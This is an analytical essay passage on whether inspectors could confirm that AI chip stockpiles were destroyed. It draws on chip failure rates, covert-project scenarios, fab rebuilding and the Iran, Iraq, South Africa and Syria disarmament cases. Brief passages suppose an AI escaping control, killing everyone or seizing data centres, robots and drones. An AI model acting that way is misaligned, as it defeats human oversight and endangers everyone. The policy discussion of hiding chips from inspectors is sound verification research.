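Meta's 9% figure probably overstates permanent losses, because operators can fix some failures by restarting the chip or replacing a cable. IFP, an American think tank, found that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. Chips can last longer than that, since developers retire working chips when better ones are available. If nobody made better chips, people would keep using the old ones.

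With no repairs, 100,000 hidden chips would shrink as follows:

| Rate of failure | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 62,000 | 39,000 |
| 2% a month | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 5% a month | 4,600 | 200 |

Better methods could make up for these losses. To keep the stock equally useful, methods have to improve by about 10% a year if 9% of the chips fail each year, or by about 27% a year if 2% fail each month. If methods improved 2.5-fold a year, wear would hardly matter. If they improved only 1.17-fold a year, a stock losing 9% a year would still become slightly more useful, but one losing 2% a month would become less useful. So whether a missed stock becomes more or less dangerous depends on how fast chips fail and how fast methods improve, and nobody knows either rate well.

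Hidden projects would also need spare chips. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of GPU errors on a large research system and estimated that operators of bigger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with failures. An owner without suppliers would have to take those spares from the original stockpile.

Chips in storage can avoid all of this wear, so they should last much longer than chips in use, though other parts may still deteriorate. Heat does some of the damage, and Goedecke notes that the better-cooled GPUs in Summit's predecessor, Titan, survived better. An owner could keep chips in storage until better methods appeared, so inspectors can't assume that a missed stockpile has worn out just because ten years have passed.

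### A few chips among many, or the only ones left

The arithmetic so far concerns what a stock can do by itself. Its danger also depends on what everybody else has.

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents for a covert project. At the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million, about half of them for AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power that others use for research.

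A reader calculated from the scenario that this project would take until about 2044 to build superintelligence, whereas an open race would have done so in 2031, and asked why it needed more than ten years to do one year's work. The authors replied that computing is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. With 500,000 H100s, each running 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the project could finish a 10^27-operation training run in about 58 days, but it would be short of chips for all the experiments needed to work out what to train.

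A covert project of this size is realistic. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Epoch AI's central estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, also exceeds the covert project's stock. Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that whoever hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

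These estimates are for a world in which legal projects keep most of the chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, concludes that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That comparison wouldn't apply if the open projects no longer existed.

One author made this point in reply to a commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry. A covert project with 100,000 hidden GPUs wouldn't gain much advantage under the original plan, but it might if everyone else had given up their chips. In the author's example, the covert project has made training methods 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040 and is a few years away from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few years of that. The author thought dismantling might still be as good as the original plan or better, and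 that it wasn't obvious how such a contest would go.

A 10- to 100-fold improvement in methods over the ten years from 2030 is only about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, so the example assumes a severe slowdown. But it leaves out wear. If the project lost 2% of its chips a month, about 9,000 would remain in 2040. A tenfold improvement in methods would then leave it with slightly less useful computing than it started with, and a hundredfold improvement would leave it with about nine times as much.

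The commenter who proposed the dismantling also replied that governments that had just blown up their own chip factories would plainly be afraid of AI and would probably not try to build it in secret. The commenter put the chance of spies discovering a covert project at 70% or more, and thought the other side would then very likely bomb it. Even a very capable AI, the commenter argued, would have to build robots and factories before it could overpower anyone, and others would notice. Under the original plan, it could try to seize data centres, robots and drones that already existed. The commenter made an exception for an AI that could build an invincible army of nanobots in a basement.

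Another commenter doubted that fear would stop governments from cheating, because each would still gain power by having a somewhat more capable AI than the other, however dangerous both believed AI to be. The first commenter replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when it isn't strictly in their interest. This is hard to settle, and there are historical examples of countries both keeping and breaking such commitments.

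Leaving the open projects in place also lets a covert project learn from their discoveries. *AI 2040* proposes limiting this by having legal developers improve their AI mainly with more chips rather than better methods, because a covert project could copy the methods but not the chips. After a dismantling, a covert project would have no powerful rivals, but it would have far fewer discoveries to copy and would have to do nearly all the research itself.

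Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, made a similar argument about abolishing nuclear weapons in his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* Countries would still know how to make the weapons, and he expected a dozen or so to keep plans for rebuilding them at very short notice and for attacking each other's facilities. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another would rebuild first, because the first few weapons would be enough to coerce or attack everyone else. Even one bomb could be decisive against countries that have none, though it would add little to the threat from thousands.

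Schelling's argument applies better to hidden chips than to rebuilding the chip industry. A government could install hidden chips and start training within months, while its rivals would have nothing comparable. Rebuilding the industry would take years, so a crisis wouldn't force anybody to strike within days. But unlike bombs, chips aren't weapons in themselves. A government with the only 100,000 GPUs left would still have to build an AI that gave it an advantage, and other countries would still have their armies and perhaps their nuclear weapons.

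How much a missed stockpile worries someone depends on what they think the danger is. If the danger is that one country will dominate the others, a small stockpile becomes more dangerous when the others disarm. If the danger is that any sufficiently capable AI will escape control and kill everyone, whether 100,000 chips are enough for such an AI doesn't depend on how many chips other countries own. Other people's chips would then help only if they ran a trustworthy AI that could stop the dangerous one. That would be a reason to keep some, as in Bostrom's suggestion that a trusted authority hold a reserve.

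### How long rebuilding would take

If the chip factories survive, they can replace a missed stockpile very quickly. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of AI chips grew by about 12 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the factories make 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than two days. Spending years hunting for a hidden stock of that size would be pointless while the factories were still running freely.

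If the factories are gone, somebody has to restore every step of production. TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to make the processors layer by layer, and each silicon wafer spends about three months in the plant. TSMC then joins each processor to stacked memory from one of the three companies that make it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company can currently do this packaging at a comparable scale or yield.

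TSMC's plant in Arizona gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a new chip factory. The company announced the plant in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and started making advanced chips in volume in late 2024. This took more than four years, even though TSMC already had working factories to copy and could get machines from ASML. A government trying to hide its plant would probably take longer.

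If the lithography machines and ASML's own factories were gone too, somebody would first have to learn to make the machines again. ASML shipped its first experimental extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use the technology for mass production until about 2019. A second attempt should go faster, because people would know that the technology works and could read the patents. They would still need suppliers for the lasers and mirrors, and engineers who knew how to make the parts work together. The *AI 2040* commenter's guess of 10 to 20 years for rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again is believable.

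Lost skills could lengthen the time needed to make chips again. Gwern pointed out that technologies "can be uninvented" when nobody remembers how to make them. He also wrote that chip factories double in cost with each generation, and that at some point nobody might be willing to pay for the next one. Neither problem would necessarily stop a government that believed a few thousand chips would let it dominate the world. Five years after the act, most of the engineers would still be alive and many could go back to work, but after thirty years a new generation would have to learn from documents and mistakes.

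If inspectors could watch only one step in chip-making, the lithography machines would give them the most time to act, because a factory for those machines would appear perhaps ten years before anybody trained a dangerous AI. Inspectors would have a few years to notice a chip plant, which would be a large construction site with a heavy demand for electricity and very pure water. Packaging is a later step, and by the time inspectors found a secret packaging line, the chips might be only months from use. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips, because it would make controls on factories more effective if less advanced chips became dangerous.

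### When older factories are enough

A covert chip factory would be much easier to build if weaker chips were enough to be dangerous, and some chips that are already old would then matter.

The V100s in Summit date from 2017, and TSMC made them without extreme ultraviolet light. A V100 has about an eighth of an H100's theoretical training speed, so Summit's 27,000 were equivalent to about 3,400 H100s. In practice they would deliver slightly less, because a larger number of slower chips is harder to keep working together. A plant with 2017 technology could still supply a project that needed 1,000 H100-equivalents by making about 8,000 chips like these.

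That isn't many chips for a factory. About 60 V100s fit on a standard wafer, so if half of them worked, 8,000 would take fewer than 300 wafers. Plants that make chips for cars, phones and network equipment often process tens of thousands of wafers a month. A government might not need a secret factory, because it could make the V100s in an openly operating one and record them as something else. An act that destroyed only the most advanced factories would leave many plants that could do this. One reader of *AI 2040* therefore wanted to shut down the older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines as well, but that would stop production of many things unrelated to AI.

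Memory and packaging would still be difficult, because the V100 needs stacked memory and a factory that could make the processor couldn't finish the chip by itself. Designers could use ordinary memory instead, but the processor would spend more time waiting for data, and the project would need more chips. So even if inspectors could no longer rely on lithography machines to reveal a project, they might still learn something by watching the three memory companies.

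Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, which would make a site easier to find. Eight V100s draw about 2.4 kW, while the one H100 they would replace draws 0.7 kW, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 34 MW with V100s instead of 10 MW. But if 1,000 H100-equivalents were enough to be dangerous, a V100 site would need only about 3.4 MW, close to the largest data centre that Clymer's satellite program missed. At that threshold, a government could make the chips in an ordinary factory and run them in a building that satellites might miss.

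## What past disarmament shows about proving that nothing is left

Inspectors have tried several times to confirm that a country had no dangerous weapons or materials left. Other countries bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Iraq lost a war and then secretly destroyed most of its own weapons. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs voluntarily. Syria handed over chemical weapons under threat of attack, but did not declare everything it had.

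| Case | What went | Records beforehand | Cooperation | Length of the check | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, since 2025 | Enrichment plants | Very good for uranium, poor for spare centrifuges | Very little since the strikes | A year and a half so far | Nothing certain yet |
| Iraq, from 1991 | Chemical and biological weapons, missiles, a nuclear programme | False declarations, and few records of secret destruction | Partial and grudging | 13 years | Almost all the weapons had gone by the early 1990s |
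| South Africa, from 1990 | Six nuclear weapons | Detailed production records | Good, after early secrecy | Two years for the main finding | Nothing that contradicted the finding |
| Syria, from 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | An incomplete declaration | Poor until the government fell | 13 years so far | More than 100 further sites may have been involved |

### Iran after the strikes

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating uranium-enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled nearly all of their roughly 22,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, according to L'Orient Today's *Work allegedly underway at mysterious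 underground site in Iran*. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities, as NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reported.

The strikes therefore seem to have worked well against the plants, but they left the uranium unaccounted for. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' past operating records. A bomb normally needs uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60%. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for up to 10 bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*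 (2026).

Inspectors started with a very good record of Iran's nuclear material. They had verified 98% of the stock and knew its chemical form and enrichment level. But on 18 November 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency couldn't say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026).

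### How inspectors lost track of the uranium

Inspectors measure a container once, close it with a numbered seal and often point a camera at it, so that they don't have to measure it again at every visit. If the seal is intact when they return, and any recording shows that nobody has touched the container, they can still rely on the old measurement. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. When they can't check the seals or the recordings, they know from the measurement only what was in the container on the day they last had it under watch.

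Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify uranium this highly enriched every month. By November 2026 they had missed about 17 of these checks in a row.

New cameras wouldn't show what happened during the gap, so inspectors would have to find the containers, weigh them, take samples and compare the total with the figure from June 2025. The bombing makes this harder, because it may have buried some containers and burst others. If inspectors recovered 400 kg, the other 41 kg, nearly enough for a bomb, might be under the rubble or in a secret store. Even with full access, they might never be as sure as they were on 12 June 2025.

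The owners also had some warning. Satellite images from 9 June 2025, four days before the bombing, show a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. The IAEA suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), but Grossi called this only a best estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* raises a similar question about a truck that a satellite photographed leaving another set of tunnels on 18 June, four days before the American strikes. That truck may have had nothing to do with uranium.

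In July 2026, Grossi still had the impression, based on earlier inspections and satellite images, that the uranium was where Iran had kept it before the war. But he added, "To be certain, we need to return to the sites" (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran's enriched uranium likely still at nuclear sites*, 2026). In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan, but satellite images can't show what a truck is carrying or whether a seal 100 metres underground is intact.

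Intelligence agencies may know more than the IAEA. On 6 December 2026, Vesti.ru's *США знают, где находится весь уран Ирана, заявил Рэтклифф* quoted CIA director John Ratcliffe as telling NBC News that the United States knew where all of Iran's enriched uranium was. He may well be right, since the United States has informants and better satellite images than the IAEA can buy. But other countries can't check his claim, and American officials were also very confident about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

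### The plant that nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, which were among the targets. Iran has told the agency that the plant was "subjected to" attack but hasn't described its condition. So nobody outside Iran can publicly confirm that the strikes hit every enrichment plant, even though Iran had declared this one.

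Inspectors also don't know how many spare centrifuges Iran built and never installed, because in February 2021, before the bombing, they lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Even a small number would matter, because one cascade (a group of linked centrifuges) of Iran's better models could probably turn 60% enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb within months. Spares equal to just 1% of the 22,000 would be 220 centrifuges, more than a typical cascade.

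Grossi's finding that nobody is repairing the bombed facilities doesn't cover new ones. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) describes continued tunnelling at a deep site near Natanz after the strikes. Iranian officials have said the site is for making centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security has also found a fortified tunnel complex, begun in December 2025, at Behjatabad, about 62 km from Isfahan. The institute thinks it may be for missiles or other major weapons, but can't rule out a nuclear purpose.

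Satellites detect this kind of construction well, but owners can hide what happens next. Israel reportedly struck a building at the Parchin military site in October 2024. The Jerusalem Post reported that later images show a new structure going up there, and that by February 2026 it was hidden under what experts say is a concrete shell.

Yonah Jeremy Bob argues in The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* that inspectors, who mainly watched centrifuges at three large plants before the bombing, now have almost none to watch. If Iran let them remove or dilute the highly enriched uranium, he thinks many inspectors could leave within months. A few would keep visiting the old plants. Others would stay in the country to respond quickly when an intelligence agency spotted something suspicious, since Iran would be more likely to build somewhere new than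 to repair the ruins. Looking for unknown sites would be a smaller job than dealing with the known stock, but it would continue indefinitely.

### Why Iran keeps the inspectors out

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped its remaining work in Iran. It has since returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

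Iran mainly argues that inspections help its enemies choose targets. It told other governments that there was no solid guarantee that inspectors' findings wouldn't be used "for further attacks", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

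The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors are ready, that there is no technical obstacle, and that Iran is stonewalling. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Both sides could be partly right. To confirm that all 440.9 kg is accounted for, inspectors need to know where every surviving container is, and an air force would want the same information. A government would refuse to give it if it was hiding uranium for a bomb, but also if it had no such plan and expected more bombing. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret programme than it would be in peacetime, but it leaves outsiders just as unable to confirm that all the uranium is accounted for.

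The strikes didn't cause all of this. Iran had stopped applying its additional protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access, in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it hadn't cooperated over undeclared material and sites. But inspectors could still visit the declared plants and check the uranium then. Because of the bombing, they lost access even to some sites that weren't bombed. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the strikes didn't damage, and in the spring of 2026 inspectors could visit only the ones at Bushehr.

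A forced disabling act would give owners of surviving chips the same motive to hide them, because anyone who admitted to having a few thousand GPUs left would be telling whoever destroyed the rest where to find them.

### Iraq and the weapons that were already gone

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. A new inspection body, UNSCOM, would supervise the destruction of the weapons and missiles, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. That October the Council also approved monitoring with no end date, using cameras, sensors and visits to factories that could make weapons.

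Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. In the summer of 1991, as inspectors began finding more than Iraq had expected, it secretly destroyed most of the hidden weapons and kept few records. This broke the terms of the ceasefire, which required destruction under supervision. It also meant that when Iraq later admitted what it had done, it couldn't prove that it had destroyed everything.

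Inspectors did best with the missiles. They dug up fragments, compared them with purchase records and eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. This worked because the missiles came from one foreign supplier in a known number, and because a missile engine leaves recognisable wreckage. Biological weapons were far harder to account for, since Iraq had grown the bacteria itself and nobody outside knew how much. The best clue was Iraq's import of about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. When inspectors pressed Iraq about this, it admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but still denied having put them into weapons.

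The next month, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government, apparently afraid of what he would say, led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. After four years of inspections, it now admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and to a rushed attempt in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb with fuel from its research reactors.

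Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. He was largely right. But the documents had shown that Iraq could hide a major programme for years, so its later denials were harder to believe, even though they were closer to the truth. If someone put the chance of a hidden stock at 90% after 1995, the earlier search formula would lower it only to 78% after a search that could find 60% of hidden stocks found nothing.

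Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. Camera monitoring and visits stopped. When a successor body, UNMOVIC, began work in November 2002, it had to investigate both the unanswered questions from 1991 and what might have happened since 1998.

Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs during its war with Iran in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document listed only 13,000. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He didn't claim they still existed. The air force might have kept poor records, or Iraq might have destroyed the bombs in 1991. But Iraq had no reliable documents to show which, and inspectors couldn't settle the question by searching, because nobody had counted the bombs.

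In December 2002, Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. The American and British governments didn't believe it. Inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found some missiles that flew farther than allowed and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpile. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, wanted months more, but the invasion began in March 2003.

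The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that took over the search after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed, and judged that the nuclear programme had also ended in 1991. Inspectors had therefore spent most of those years looking for weapons that no longer existed. Some of the confusion came from fear. According to the group, scientists who had poured anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 were too frightened of him to admit it.

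Iraq was right on the main point in 2002 but couldn't prove it. The war that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The American and British governments had other reasons for invading, so better records might not have prevented it. But the missing weapons were their main public argument, and that argument would have been much weaker if somebody had filmed the destruction in 1991 and counted the weapons destroyed.

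Even then, some chemical weapons remained in Iraq. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs there between 2004 and 2011. Iraq had made them before 1991, and most were corroded and useless for their original purpose, though some injured the soldiers who handled them. Inspectors would have failed if they had needed to confirm that no chemical shell remained anywhere in Iraq, but what mattered was whether Iraq still had a usable arsenal, and it did not.

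Monitoring factories worked better than searching for old weapons. Together with sanctions and the threat of force, it seems to have stopped Iraq from rebuilding, even though no one had established what happened to the 6,500 bombs. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC only in 2007, after a foreign army had occupied the country, its government had fallen, and the Survey Group had questioned many of the scientists in custody.

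### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and started a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered them dismantled. Workers took the weapons apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and stored it. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and IAEA inspectors arrived that November to check the country's list of nuclear material.

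At first South Africa didn't tell inspectors that it had ever had a bomb. De Klerk announced this only in March 1993, after his government had shredded the weapon designs and many other documents, so the country was less open than people sometimes say. But the government had kept the daily operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium, and the inspectors turned out to need these most.

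With those records, inspectors could work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have made and compare it with what was in storage. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into an enriched product and waste. It doesn't create or destroy any uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. If F is the weight of natural uranium fed in, and the concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste are f, p and w, the weight of the product is

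F × (f − w) / (p − w)

Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, enriched some of it to 90% uranium-235 and left waste containing 0.3% uranium-235. It should have made about 458 kg of product. If the waste actually contained 0.31%, the plant would have made about 447 kg, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the waste changes the estimate by about 11 kg. These figures are invented, but real inspectors face the same difficulty, and it is worse when a plant has run for years with breakdowns and changing output.

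The inspectors' first calculations didn't match South Africa's figures. They went through the plant's logs, measured waste and talked to former workers, and concluded that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. Each South African weapon used roughly 55 kg, so errors of a few kilograms were too small to hide one. After de Klerk revealed the programme, the inspectors also visited the sites where South Africa had built and stored the weapons, and watched workers make two underground test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

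In September 1993, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete or that South Africa had kept any part of the weapons programme. The report came about two years after the first inspections and only six months after the announcement. The agency took until 2010 to reach its stronger conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. South Africa remains under ordinary safeguards, like other countries with nuclear material, but nobody is still looking for bombs beyond the six it declared.

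South Africa was an unusually easy case. It had one plant that made weapons-grade uranium and only a few hundred kilograms of the product. Its government was about to negotiate an end to apartheid and wanted better relations with the rest of the world, so it had much to gain from convincing other countries that the weapons were gone. The ANC government that took power in 1994 had no reason to protect the apartheid government's secrets. More than thirty years later, nothing has contradicted the finding.

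### Syria's incomplete list

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014, and the OPCW confirmed their destruction. The process worked well as a check on what Syria had declared.

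But in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and its many amendments did not resolve their doubts. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, several times as many as he had declared. The new government has let inspectors in, but they may find less than was there when Assad fell, because Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days and looters may have reached others.

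Syria also provides an older example of a strike followed by a long check. Israel's bombing in 2007 plainly destroyed the country's secret reactor within minutes, but finding out whether there was anything else took a change of government. After the strike, Syria cleared the wreckage, put up another building and denied that there had been a reactor. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and it couldn't settle its questions about related sites. In *Syria*, a British statement to the IAEA's board, Farrey (2026) credits the new government with significant steps to help resolve nuclear issues that had been outstanding for fifteen years.

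### What force changes

In each case, inspectors became confident mainly by tracing where materials and weapons had gone, rather than by searching everywhere. They used operating logs to account for South Africa's uranium, and purchase records and wreckage to account for Iraq's missiles. Where Iraq had no such records, 700 inspections couldn't replace them. Military force tends to destroy this kind of evidence. Bombs bury containers and break seals, and the people who know what was there stop talking to inspectors.

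The effect depends on the kind of force, however. An air strike destroys a building but leaves its owners in control of the site. An occupying army can look anywhere, seize documents and question officials. In little more than a year, the Iraq Survey Group settled most of the questions that inspectors had been asking since 1991. Yudkowsky's nanomachines would be more like the occupation, since they would go everywhere and nobody could keep them out. But they would only melt GPUs, without gathering evidence such as a warehouse manager's account of a shipment that left the week before.

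Whoever carried out such an act could at least avoid Iraq's mistake of 1991 by leaving each melted chip where it was, with its serial number readable. If the machines left only dust, or owners cleared away the remains, it would be much harder to work out how many chips had been destroyed.

Formal consent isn't enough either. Assad signed the treaty, and South Africa let inspectors work for sixteen months before mentioning its bombs. It seems to matter more whether a government gains by being believed. De Klerk's government did, and so does Syria's new one. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but according to the Survey Group he also wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction, and he couldn't fully convince the UN that he had disarmed without convincing Iran too.

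A worldwide chip agreement could give many governments a reason to want to be believed, because each would want the others to comply. Destroying chips without an agreement would instead put those governments in Iran's position.

Four cases can't establish a general law, and the states that gave up weapons willingly may have been easier to inspect. If Iran's government had been as eager as de Klerk's to prove its compliance, nobody would have bombed it. But comparing Iran before and after June 2025 keeps the country the same, and inspectors went from verifying 98% of a stock to not knowing where any of it was.

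### How far chips resemble weapons

Uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later, which has helped nuclear inspectors a great deal. Inspectors in Syria found such particles even after the reactor building was gone. Chips leave no similar trace in a warehouse, even if it once held 10,000 GPUs, after the owner has moved them.

On the other hand, a dangerous stock of chips is likely to be much larger than a dangerous stock of uranium. All of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% could fit on one truck. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 H100s in their servers would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and fill roughly 80 large trucks. Moving them in the four days before a strike would be conspicuous. But 1,000 H100s would weigh only 16 tonnes and could fit on one truck, so this advantage disappears if a stock that small is dangerous.

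A find is harder to interpret when the item has civilian uses. Iran is the only Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60%, so finding any at an undeclared site would cause immediate alarm. But a working GPU found after a disabling act might belong to somebody who just wanted to keep playing games. Much of the equipment in Iraq's biological programme was similarly ambiguous, because it could equally well have made vaccines or animal feed, and inspectors found that part of Iraq's declaration the hardest to check.

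In another respect chips are more like the Scuds, because inspectors could start from the manufacturers' sales figures rather than the owners' declarations. The two missing Scuds were about 0.24% of the total. If inspectors failed to account for the same share of the roughly 32 million H100-equivalents that existed in mid-2026, about 78,000 would be missing. The missing missiles were a minor problem, but that much computing power in the wrong hands could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a year.

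For inspectors, the biggest advantage of chips over centrifuges is that chips are harder to rebuild in secret. Iran can make centrifuges in ordinary-looking workshops, but nobody could make a modern AI chip in one. So new, unknown sites, which worry inspectors most in Iran, should be the easier part of the problem with advanced chips, as long as nobody can build a dangerous AI with older ones.

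## What the least intrusive adequate check would look like

No inspection could confirm that there are no AI chips anywhere and never will be. Inspectors could check a narrower claim much more reliably, such as "no site has held more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in the ten years since the act". Satellite images reveal most sites above roughly that size unless somebody is hiding them. Inspectors also wouldn't need to check people's gaming computers, and they could stop inspecting after ten years.

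### Choosing the claim

The inspection workload depends most on the size limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, about as much as 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, about as much as 100 H100s. Inspectors could visit all of the larger ones within a year or so, but visiting all 30,000 would take a far bigger organisation.

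The word "site" leaves a loophole, because an owner could split 50,000 chips among ten places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, close the loophole by treating all the chips one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. The claim then becomes "nobody controls more than 10,000 H100-equivalents". This describes the danger better, but satellites can't show who controls a building, so inspectors would also need ownership and sales records.

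A successful disabling act makes part of verification much easier. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking how people use the AI chips they have declared and checking that nobody has undeclared ones. Most of the technology they discuss is for finding out what known data centres are computing. If the act leaves no permitted AI data centres, inspectors only need to know whether the chips exist, and don't have to examine anyone's code, training data or customers.

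### Four levels of checking

The least intrusive check is a single count of chips at the time of the act. Inspectors would compare the number of chips destroyed with manufacturers' sales records, visit large data centres and follow up any big discrepancies. This could take a few months. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives governments 120 days to find and register every sizeable cluster of AI chips on their territory. A count would probably catch a company that had kept 10,000 chips running in an ordinary data centre. It could easily miss chips in storage or under a mountain, and it would not cover chips made the following year.

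Monitoring chip production as well would deal with most of that last problem. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. It allowed inspections for thirteen years. Inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile, but they couldn't enter the factories. Chip inspectors would have to go inside, because a box of AI chips looks much like a box of phone chips from the gate. They could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Under their draft, monitoring of a plant ends once inspectors have overseen its closure or conversion. Someone would still have to watch for new plants,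 and for old ones secretly making older chips.

Monitoring production can't reveal a stockpile that the count missed. To find one, inspectors need the power to visit a suspected site when a satellite image, a purchase record or an informant gives them a reason. The draft treaty requires governments to let them in within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Informants and their families would get asylum, and secrecy clauses in their contracts wouldn't bind them. These powers would work best against projects with many staff, and might miss a few hundred chips kept by five loyal people.

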